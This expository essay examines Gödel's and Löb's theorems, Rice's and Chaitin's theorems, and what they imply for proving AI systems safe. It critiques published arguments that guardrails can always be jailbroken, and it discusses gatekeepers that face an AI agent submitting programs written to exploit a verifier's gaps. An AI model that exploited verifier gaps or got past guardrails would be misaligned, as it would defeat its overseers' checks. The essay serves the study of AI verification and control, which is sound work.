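# Gödel's Incompleteness, Löb's Theorem and Whether an AI System Can Prove or Trust Its Own Safety

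## What Gödel's and Löb's theorems say

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of what a system of axioms can prove. Roughly, the first theorem is that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements, and the second is that such a set cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955, Martin Löb published a related theorem about statements of the form "if these axioms prove φ, then φ is true", where φ (phi) stands for any sentence. He showed that the axioms prove such a statement only if they also prove φ.

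Together, these results limit what a reasoner can prove about its own reasoning. Suppose a reasoner, human or machine, works from a fixed set of axioms and accepts every correct proof from them. If it sees a proof that 7 is prime, it agrees that 7 is prime. But if the axioms are consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that everything they prove is true. An AI system that had to vouch for its own future conclusions, or for a successor that reasons from the same axioms, would seem to need that statement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cited Löb's theorem so often that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to explain why. His short answer, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, is that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

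### Formal systems and two kinds of reliability

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms and rules of inference, written in a language precise enough for a program to check whether a line is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of such steps, so a program can routinely check it, even if finding it took centuries. Logicians write "the system proves φ" to mean that a proof of φ from these axioms exists, even if nobody has written it down.

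The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA has a few axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. By induction, if zero has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. Induction gives one axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given statement is one of them. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is far stronger, and with the axiom of choice added, it covers all of ordinary mathematics.

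A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system may not be sound, since it can prove something false without contradicting itself. An inconsistent system proves every statement, because any statement can be derived from a contradiction.

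For a system to prove anything about its own proofs, its language must be able to describe them, but PA's language only describes numbers. Gödel solved this by giving each formula and each proof a code number. "The number p codes a proof of the sentence with code number n" is then a relation between two numbers, like "p is divisible by n", and PA can settle any particular case of it by calculation. Adding "there is a number p such that" to the front gives the provability predicate, a formula of arithmetic that holds of n exactly when the sentence with code n has a proof. Logicians abbreviate it with a box, so □φ means "there is a proof of φ in the system".

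### Gödel's two theorems

Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, gives the popular summary of the first theorem, that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete because some truths will not follow from its axioms. This summary leaves out the theorem's conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* spells out. A program must be able to recognise the axioms, and the system must be consistent and contain a certain amount of arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication. If any of these conditions is dropped, a system can be complete. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, settles every question in its language. An inconsistent system also settles every question, by proving both answers. Taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as axioms would leave nothing unsettled either,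 but no program could recognise those axioms.

Gödel's proof builds a specific sentence that the system can neither prove nor refute. Take a formula with one blank in it, and fill the blank with the formula's own code number. Call this operation diagonalising the formula. Now let D be the formula "the diagonalisation of formula number __ has no proof", and diagonalise D. The resulting sentence, G, amounts to the claim that the diagonalisation of D has no proof. But the diagonalisation of D is G. So PA proves the equivalence

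G ↔ ¬□G

where ¬ means "not". The same trick works for any property the language can express, a fact that logicians call the diagonal lemma.

Suppose PA proved G. PA can prove that any actual proof is valid, so it would also prove □G. But G is equivalent to ¬□G in PA, so PA would prove ¬□G too and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Now suppose PA proved ¬G. Then it would prove □G, which says that some number codes a proof of G. If PA is consistent, no number does, and PA can prove this for each number individually. Gödel ruled out this second case by assuming slightly more than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a variant of G for which consistency alone rules out both cases.

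If a system is consistent and its provability predicate has the ordinary form, its Gödel sentence G is true. People often infer this from reading G as "G is unprovable", but Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, warns against relying on that reading. The diagonal lemma shows that the system can prove G equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable, which doesn't make the two the same in meaning. Smith also constructs unsound systems whose Gödel sentences are false.

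The second theorem builds on the first half of that argument. Let ⊥ stand for an absurdity such as 0 = 1. The arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥, or Con for short, then expresses that PA is consistent. The reasoning behind "if PA is consistent, then G has no proof" is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves Con → ¬□G, and therefore Con → G. If PA also proved Con, it would prove G. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so it does not prove Con either. John von Neumann heard Gödel mention the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, worked out the second on his own, and wrote to Gödel about it that November.

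### Löb's theorem, line by line

"Elementary enough for PA to carry out" hides some labour. The second theorem needs a little more arithmetic than the first, and it also depends on how one writes the provability predicate. Three requirements, the derivability conditions, are what the standard argument uses. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives, they are:

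- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. (Given a proof, PA can check it.)
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (PA can chain two proofs together.)
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. (PA can carry out the reasoning behind D1.)

None of these is the statement □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ". This separates provability from knowledge, since logics of knowledge normally include the principle that whatever one knows is true. A consistent formal system of PA's strength cannot have the corresponding principle about its own proofs as a general law. Löb's theorem shows that the system proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

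Löb's theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had considered a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* has a proof. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it always does. He also stated a stronger, general theorem: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Löb credited the general version to the journal's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

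Löb's paper also contains an informal version of the argument. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then the condition in B holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, A is true. That conditional is B itself, so B is true, and hence A is true. The textbook of the Open Logic Project runs the argument with "Santa Claus exists" as the conclusion. In English this is a paradox. In PA it becomes a theorem once "provable" replaces "true", because the step from "provable" to "true" then needs a justification, which the hypothesis □φ → φ provides.

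Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). *The diagonal lemma.*
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). *From the left-to-right half of line 1, by D1.*
3. □L → □(□L → φ). *From line 2, by D2.*
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). *From line 3, by D2 again.*
5. □L → □□L. *D3.*
6. □L → □φ. *From lines 4 and 5.*
7. □L → φ. *From line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.*
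8. L. *From line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.*
9. □L. *From line 8, by D1.*
10. φ. *From lines 7 and 9.*

The proof uses the assumption only once, at line 7, so the earlier lines hold for any φ. *Löb's Theorem* (Bailitis, 2024) gives a version of the proof that has been machine-checked in the theorem prover Isabelle. It builds on Lawrence Paulson's earlier formalisation of Gödel's theorems.

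The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The assumption becomes □⊥ → ⊥, "if PA proves an absurdity, then the absurdity is true", which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, that is, Con. The conclusion becomes ⊥. So if PA proves Con, it also proves an absurdity. A consistent PA therefore does not prove Con.

### A worked example

Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have looked for a proof ever since. Write g for the conjecture, expressed in the language of PA, and consider the statement

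□g → g

or "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds". It sounds like a platitude. Anyone who trusts PA believes it without knowing the first thing about prime numbers. Yet by Löb's theorem PA proves the platitude only if PA proves the conjecture. A proof of □g → g would be a spectacular event in number theory, because the ten lines above would turn it into a proof of g. And if g has no proof in PA, whether because it is false or because it is true and needs stronger axioms, then the platitude has no proof in PA either.

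Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. Then some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and PA can confirm this by checking the finitely many pairs of smaller primes. So if the conjecture is false, PA refutes it, and if PA also proved it, PA would be inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent and proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. Every step of this argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves Con → (□g → g), where Con is the statement that PA is consistent, g is the conjecture, and □g is the statement that PA proves g. To derive □g → g from this, PA would need only a proof of Con, which it doesn't have if it is consistent.

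The collection of all statements □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ, is called the reflection principle or soundness schema. It is the closest a system can come to asserting its own soundness. Alfred Tarski showed that the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so "everything PA proves is true" has to be expressed as a list of instances rather than a single sentence. The consistency statement Con is the instance with φ = ⊥. Smith proves that adding Con to PA has exactly the same effect as adding every instance of reflection for sentences like Goldbach's conjecture, which claim that every number passes some mechanical test.

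For other sentences, consistency does not guarantee truth, and a consistent system can prove a false one. Suppose we add the false axiom ¬Con, "PA is inconsistent", to PA. The new system is consistent if PA is, because it could be inconsistent only if PA proved Con, which a consistent PA does not. But the new system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms, and no such number exists.

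Errors of this sort are in one way worse than contradictions, because they can be harder to detect. Smith makes this point while discussing David Hilbert's hope, in the 1920s, of using modest methods to certify powerful mathematics as safe. If a system is inconsistent, a finite derivation of a contradiction exists, and in principle someone can always find it and recognise it with elementary logic. But when a consistent system proves something false about numbers and PA cannot prove the truth, detecting the error requires some other method, which may not be available.

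### Accepting a proof and vouching for all proofs

PA proves the reflection statement □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. If φ is a theorem, then so is □φ → φ, since any conditional with a provable conclusion is provable. Löb's theorem gives the converse, that if PA proves □φ → φ, then it also proves φ. The reflection statement is therefore provable only where it is redundant, and PA cannot prove it in advance while leaving open whether φ is provable.

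The same gap appears in an even simpler form. If PA is consistent, then for each particular number p it proves "p does not code a proof of 0 = 1", since this can be checked by decoding p. But PA cannot prove Con, the general sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1".

PA also cannot prove, of any sentence, that PA does *not* prove it. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA proved "PA does not prove φ", it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Smith observes that a theory may prove a lot about what it can prove and nothing about what it cannot. A program that searched through PA's proofs without limit and acted on what it found could not establish, reasoning in PA alone, that the search would never reach a given conclusion, even a ridiculous one.

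A person working in PA does not feel restricted in this way, and Smith sketches why. Someone immersed in the system accepts what it proves. On reflection, she is also prepared to endorse any instance of □φ → φ that she comes across, at least for sentences of Goldbach's form, and she can do so without surveying everything PA proves and judging it consistent. Whether this avoids a judgement of consistency is debatable. Either way, she has gone beyond PA, because each instance she endorses that PA does not prove is in effect a new axiom. The enlarged system has the same limit on what it can prove about itself, and repeating the process leads to hierarchies of ever stronger theories.

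### Why a self-proof would be poor evidence

Even if a system proved its own consistency, the proof would give no reassurance to anyone who seriously doubts the system's axioms, because it relies on those same axioms. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

For PA and systems like it, the position is worse, because the second theorem implies that a proof of Con in PA would show that PA is inconsistent. A consistent system can also prove its own inconsistency. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is an example. It proves its own inconsistency because it contains PA, and so is inconsistent if PA is.

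A system can also be made to prove its own consistency by changing the definition of "proof". Smith gives an example based on the way mathematicians check new results against what they already accept. A derivation of φ counts as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code number reaches the opposite conclusion. This changes nothing for a consistent system, which has no opposing derivations. Under this definition, a weak fragment of arithmetic can prove that no system "proves" both a statement and its negation. But this holds even for inconsistent systems, because the definition disqualifies whichever of two conflicting derivations has the larger code number. Smith concludes that such consistency sentences are useless in themselves. The redefined predicate fails to satisfy all the derivability conditions, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to some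 weaker systems, because they contain too little arithmetic.

This suggests that lacking the self-proof does little to reduce confidence in PA, since nobody sensible believed in PA because of such a proof. The more serious problem is that a reasoner confined to PA can't use "whatever PA proves is true" as a premise, however good the outside reasons for believing it. The reasoner may need that premise to reach a conclusion about a decision it has to make or about another machine that also uses PA.

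### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem suggests that PA is unreliable. The second theorem shows that if a system like PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con, the statement that it is consistent. Among such systems, only inconsistent ones can prove Con.

The theorems concern what can be derived inside one particular system, so they do not rule out knowing that PA is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the second theorem leaves open whether a system can be shown consistent by a conclusive argument of a kind mathematicians generally accept, and that for many systems this is perfectly possible. ZF proves that PA is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof from weaker assumptions, using a principle of induction along an ordering that continues past all the ordinary whole numbers, up to a point called ε₀. The second theorem implies that PA cannot prove this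 form of induction valid, but even mathematicians with strict constructive standards can accept it.

The first theorem, too, is about what a given system can prove. It doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, as people often think, because any sentence that one system fails to prove is provable in another, trivially so in a system that takes it as an axiom. The difficulty is finding axioms that deserve belief. According to the encyclopedia, today's ordinary mathematical methods are not enough to prove truths that even ZF with the axiom of choice leaves unproved. They are more than enough to prove the consistency of PA, but each of the available proofs assumes something that PA does not, and a person who really doubts induction on the whole numbers must ask whether induction up to ε₀ is any easier to believe.

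## The case that incompleteness rules out guaranteed AI safety

People who think Gödel's theorems rule out guaranteed AI safety have a good reason for applying theorems about arithmetic to AI. A program's run is a calculation, so claims about what programs do are claims about arithmetic. "This program never takes a forbidden action" has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, since both are claims that every item in an endless series passes a mechanical test.

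Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Although it is short and easy to read, nobody can at present certify that it is safe.

On this view, no general method of proving AI systems safe can exist. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the broad claim that even with a precise target, it is generally infeasible to build or certify a system that reliably meets it in open-ended conditions. The oldest mathematical support for this is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

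### Rice's theorem

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If some program D could, we could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when run on its own code. G loops forever if D outputs "halts", and stops if D outputs "runs forever". When we run G on its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicted, so D is wrong in this case and no program like D can exist.

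Rice extended this to nearly everything one might want to know about what programs do. A property is behavioural if two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it. Never sending an email is a behavioural property, unlike being under a thousand lines long. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program can correctly decide for all programs whether they have it.

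To prove it, take the idle program, which runs forever and does nothing visible. Suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since a program that decides one also decides the other.) Some program Q has the property. Given any machine M and input w, write a new program that does the following:

1. Run M on w, showing nothing.
2. If that run ever finishes, behave exactly like Q.

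If M halts on w, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. Otherwise, it behaves like the idle program and lacks the property. A program that could decide the property in every case would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible.

When the property in question is safety, the idle program is safe and Q is any program that takes the forbidden action. The new program in effect tries to solve a puzzle and takes the forbidden action if it succeeds, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues. Großmann cites their 2021 paper for the claim that nobody can decide in general, while a sufficiently expressive system is running, whether an action will cause harm.

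The failure is one-sided. If a program takes the forbidden action, running it for long enough will prove this, but no finite record of a run can prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle proves that for some other requirements, no checker can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every violation. One such requirement is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Another is that every customer must eventually get an answer, where even a year's wait doesn't show that the answer will never come.

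Rice's theorem also gives a version of Gödel's first theorem. If a sound formal system whose axioms a program can recognise proved "p is safe" for every safe program p, we could decide whether any program is safe by running it while searching through the system's proofs. An unsafe program would eventually take the forbidden action, and for a safe one the search would eventually find the proof. Rice's theorem rules out any such method of deciding safety, so every such system fails to prove that some safe program is safe.

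Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given "rulebook" cannot certify. A rulebook is a program that checks finite certificates of safety, and he assumes that it never certifies an unsafe program. His program q searches through all possible certificates for one that certifies q itself, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. The rulebook cannot certify q, because q would then take that action and the certificate would be false. So the search never ends, q never takes the forbidden action, and q is safe. Since q consists of the rulebook's code plus a fixed wrapper, a rulebook of n bits cannot certify some safe program of about n bits. He built q for four simple rulebooks, 64 to 409 characters long, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters.

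Real computers have limited memory, and nobody runs a program forever. If a program runs for at most T steps, its safety is decidable, because we can run it for T steps and watch. But Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this. Consider a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, takes the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise stays idle. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on this program. If memory is limited but time is not, a machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, and the worst-case checking time grows at about that rate. A check that is possible in principle may therefore be far too slow to use in the worst case.

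The argument also covers systems that rewrite themselves. If a fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and the next version's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, then "the next version is safe" is a behavioural property of the current program. If the rule produces safe versions of some programs and unsafe versions of others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will be safe.

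Knowing that the current version of a program is safe is not always enough to determine whether the next version is safe. Suppose the next version silently runs the current one on the input 0 and takes the forbidden action if it gets an answer. If the current version is safe, the next is safe exactly when the current one never answers on that input, and by Turing's theorem no program can determine this for all safe programs. A developer may still be able to keep a changing system certified by restricting the update rule to changes that she can prove harmless.

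### Chaitin's theorem and complex cases

Rice's theorem does little to identify which safe systems a verifier will miss. A version of incompleteness that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974 seems to identify them as those that contain too much information. Information here is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which for a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

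There are 2<sup>20,000</sup> strings of 20,000 bits, but fewer than 2<sup>19,990</sup> programs shorter than 19,990 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, of these strings has a program that short. So over 99.9% of them have no program shorter than 19,990 bits.

Yet a modest formal system cannot prove this about a single one of those strings. Suppose the system is sound and a 10,000-bit program can list all its theorems. We can modify the program so that it stops at the first theorem of the form "string x has no program shorter than 19,990 bits" and prints x. The number 19,990 takes up only 15 bits, so we can allow 1,000 bits for all the changes. If the modified program stopped, it would be an 11,000-bit program that prints x, contradicting the theorem. Since the system is sound, the program never stops and the system has no such theorem.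 A bigger system would also have a threshold at which such proofs become impossible, but it would be higher.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to AI. He encodes a single interaction as a string x, which contains the input, the AI system's output and the policy that the output has to satisfy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of x. He proves that for every sound formal system whose theorems a program can list, and that can express these statements, there is a threshold above which, for every n, the system proves no statement of the form

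P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

or "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". The proof is Chaitin's, with P(x) carried along. Hasan also assumes that compliant interactions are common, making up at least some fixed fraction of the strings of infinitely many lengths, and this guarantees that some of them are highly complex. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above any given level of complexity.

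But the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem is about proving both that an output complies with a policy and that K(x) > n, and the system already fails on K(x) > n alone, which nobody needs to prove. A carmaker wants to know whether the car kept its distance, not whether the record of the drive is incompressible. Similarly, half of all outputs comply with the policy "the first bit of the output is 0". Many of these are about as complex as strings of their length can be, yet a checker can certify every one of them by reading one bit.

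A similar claim holds for policies that are harder to check. Suppose no program can list all the compliant cases, as when the cases are programs and the policy is never to take a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound verifier then fails to certify infinitely many compliant cases, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the ones it certifies would complete the list. Only finitely many strings have complexity below a given bound, so some of the missed cases lie above it. But the limit here comes from the halting problem, and complexity adds only a way of measuring the cases.

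Hasan's own answer is to have each output come with a proof that it complies, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This is often good engineering, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but it doesn't get around his theorem. He already defines a verifier as a program that checks proofs supplied to it, and if a compliant case has no proof in the system, no proof can be supplied. Pérez-Acle notes the same limit in proof-carrying code, the established version of this idea for software: it accepts exactly the programs that come with proofs and excludes infinitely many safe ones.

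### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

Hasan was inspired by Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which concerns guardrails, the filters and rules that companies use to stop chatbots from producing harmful content. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the paper as a preprint in December 2025 and published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST calls the journal peer-reviewed. The papers by Hasan, Großmann and Pérez-Acle are preprints.

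Vassilev writes Γ (gamma) for the set of prompts that a policy defines as unacceptable and blocks. He calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones, and secure if attackers cannot force it to do otherwise. He models the guardrails as a checker that receives a statement T, such as "prompt x is unacceptable under the policy", and a proposed proof p. The checker returns 1 exactly when T is true and p is a proof that it can verify.

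His theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T about something unacceptable under the policy that the checker never confirms, whatever proof it receives. He concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will get past it and "jailbreak" the system, making it produce output the guardrails should have blocked. In NIST's announcement, he says that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts."

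Vassilev first shows that Γ is infinite. If Γ had a longest prompt, an attacker could make a longer one by putting a harmless question about the weather, followed by "Ignore this", in front of it. Vassilev then chooses T to be "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt in Γ, and the rest follows Chaitin's argument. A short program goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker confirms T. If it found one, it would be a short program that outputs x, and T would be false. So the checker never confirms T, although T is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.

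The proof therefore shows only that the checker cannot confirm that x is complex. To conclude that x gets past the guardrails, Vassilev would need to show that the checker cannot confirm that x is *unacceptable*, which the proof does not do. A filter can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions without computing how far the request can be compressed. The proof even assumes that a program can identify the unacceptable prompts, because the short program has to go through Γ and nothing else.

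A chatbot that refuses every prompt is useless, but no prompt can jailbreak it. For this chatbot, Γ contains every possible prompt, and the theorem still holds because there are still prompts whose complexity the checker cannot confirm. So the theorem can't imply that some harmful prompt always gets through. Vassilev's definition of alignment does require usefulness, in that the system must process acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses that requirement.

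In at least some settings, Rice's theorem rules out a perfect safety filter. Suppose users send a chatbot programs to run, and the policy forbids any program that would ever contact an outside server. Any filter must sometimes allow a forbidden program, block a permitted one or fail to answer. A filter that never did any of these would decide a non-trivial property of program behaviour, which Rice's theorem shows no algorithm can do. A designer who puts safety first can choose a filter that blocks every forbidden program but also blocks some permitted ones.

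It is less clear that ordinary requests in English raise the same problem. One of Vassilev's examples is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, academic cryptography or instructions for an attack. This ambiguity is a difficulty for any filter, but it doesn't come from incompleteness.

Real chatbots also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. For any fixed policy that gives a definite verdict on each prompt, a table of every prompt and its verdict would be a perfect guardrail. Nobody could build it, but no theorem of logic rules it out. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this situation. In one of the two cases in its proof, every unacceptable prompt can be output by some program of at most n bits, so T is false for all of them. He counts this case as satisfying the theorem because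 the checker does not confirm T. But satisfying the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker fails to confirm.

NIST reports three recommendations from Vassilev. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should search constantly for new adversarial prompts. Developers should keep updating the guardrails against the prompts they find. Organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible, but the record of actual attacks supports it better than the argument from incompleteness does. Vassilev cites findings by Zou and colleagues, from a large public competition in 2025, that prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

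### Every verifier misses some system

Rice's theorem, together with the argument about searching through proofs, establishes only that every sound verifier fails to certify some safe system. It does not show that any particular AI system lacks a proof of safety. Inferring that some particular safe system cannot be certified by any sound verifier swaps the order of the quantifiers "every" and "some". The same mistake would lead from "everyone has a mother" to "somebody is everyone's mother".

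A program could list all the proofs in PA and take a forbidden action if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this program is safe, but PA cannot prove it safe, since that would amount to proving Con. ZF can prove the program safe because it proves Con. Similarly, the rulebook cannot certify Pérez-Acle's program q, but his argument shows that q is safe if the rulebook is sound. We could add "q is safe" to the rulebook, which would remain sound but would then fail to certify some other safe program.

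In this sense, for any safe program, some sound verifier could certify it, if only by having that program on a list. But this is of little use, since we need a verifier that we have good reason to trust. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has pressed this point in his work on what he calls verifier theory. In a 2017 paper in *Physica Scripta*, he described a regress in which whatever verifies an AI system may itself be faulty and so needs its own verifier, which needs verifying in turn. Similarly, ZF can prove that PA is consistent, but relying on that proof requires trusting ZF.

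This regress is a good argument against claims of absolute certainty, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems and applies just as well to the calculations behind a bridge. If "guaranteed safe" means safe beyond all possible doubt, then nothing is guaranteed safe. The regress still leaves open a weaker guarantee, in which people have checked a proof that safety follows from assumptions they have good reason to accept.

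A better reply to the objection about quantifiers is that the developer does not always get to choose the program. She may have already fixed her verifier when an AI agent submits programs written to exploit its gaps. Pérez-Acle has this situation in mind, and "for every verifier, some program" is the right order for it. If the agent submits q, however, the gatekeeper finds no certificate and doesn't run it. No harm follows, and in this case the users lose only a program that does nothing. Incompleteness in a sound verifier reduces usefulness rather than safety, provided that nobody runs what the verifier has not approved.

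Pérez-Acle builds usefulness into the problem directly. Let P be the set of safe programs, and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A of admitted programs such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

meaning that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can manage this exactly when some set between O and P is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine what belongs to it. If O contains every safe program, no such set exists. If O contains only programs of a simple, recognisable kind, one may well exist, and designers can often work within such restrictions. Refusing everything makes A empty, which fails as soon as there is one program that the gatekeeper has to admit.

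Pérez-Acle tested how often a gatekeeper would fail if nobody were trying to defeat it. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple model computer, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". He does not claim that his figures describe AI systems, and random instructions for a toy machine are a poor guide to them.

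Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks that developers train, rather than random programs or programs written with verification in mind, and a verifier may or may not be able to handle them. Großmann cites evidence that verification can be very hard even when every run is finite. Verifying simple properties of one common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. The worst case is harder still for one idealised type of transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. But he grants that these worst-case results don't show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

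His more serious worry, which has little to do with incompleteness, is that a developer trying to prove her system is aligned with human values might not have a fixed statement to prove. Those values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, partly because of AI systems themselves.

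## The case that designers can still prove particular systems safe

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for every program. An engineer only has to certify the program she intends to run, and she usually decides how to write it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes this argument in a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He writes that people often cite the halting problem to show that nobody can verify software in general, but that he and his colleagues design their systems to be verifiable.

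Designing for verification means keeping to a class of programs that is easy to analyse. Suppose a programming language allows repetition only in loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Every program in this language eventually halts, so nobody has to solve the halting problem for it. A compiler can check whether a program follows the rule by reading its text, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text. However, some programs that halt break the rule, and the engineer has to rewrite them or do without them. Like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, she admits only a recognisable set of safe programs, which leaves out some safe ones.

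### A gate that clips a number

Suppose a hospital pump delivers a drug at a rate chosen by a planner, a large neural network that nobody has verified. The planner proposes a number x, in millilitres an hour. Before the number reaches the pump, it passes through a short program, the gate, which computes

g(x) = 0 if x < 0, 10 if x > 10, and x otherwise.

We can prove that g(x) is between 0 and 10 for every number x by checking three cases. If x is below 0, g(x) is 0. If x is above 10, g(x) is 10. Otherwise, g(x) is x, which is already between 0 and 10.

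The proof makes no assumption about how the planner arrives at x. The planner could be badly trained or trying to kill the patient. It could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and propose a rate of 11 if it finds one. Nobody knows whether that planner would ever propose 11, but if it did, the gate would turn 11 into 10. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a function clips an image classifier's confidence score to between 0 and 1.

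The proof assumes that the pump takes its rate only from the gate, that the planner can't rewrite the gate, and that the planner produces a number. If the planner might search forever, the engineer can add a timer that sends a default rate when no answer arrives within a second.

Even "every number" needs care on a real computer, because the usual format for decimals includes a special value called "not a number", which results from operations like dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether this value is below or above something is false. A gate that tests for x < 0, then for x > 10, and otherwise passes x on will therefore send "not a number" to the pump. The engineer can avoid this by testing whether x is at least 0 and at most 10, and sending the default whenever the test fails.

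None of this shows that a rate between 0 and 10 is safe. If the drug is concentrated or the patient is a child, 10 may be fatal. Even if a rate of 10 is harmless for an hour, it may be dangerous for a day, when it adds up to 240 millilitres. The default rate of 0 may kill a patient who depends on the drug. The engineer could extend the gate to cap the daily total, and prove that it does, but somebody would still have to choose the cap using evidence about how the drug affects the body.

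### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues apply the same approach to AI systems in general. They call a system aligned if a "judge" function approves its output for every input, and they accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. But designers can start with a finite set of components proved to have a desired property, and combine them only through operations proved to preserve it. This gives an infinite list of systems that have the property by construction.

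The system can also run the judge, J, on each output before releasing it. If J approves the output, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system releases a default that J approves. The combined system then satisfies J on every input, as long as the network and the judge both halt.

A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. A chatbot runs its network repeatedly, adding a piece of text each time, until the network produces an end marker. The marker may never come, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent puts the chatbot inside another loop, which may also never end. In the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose giving the whole system a counter, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces it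 into a final state it cannot leave. They also point out that judging single outputs gives no guarantee about an agent's behaviour as a whole. For example, each hour's rate could pass the pump's gate even though the day's total is harmful.

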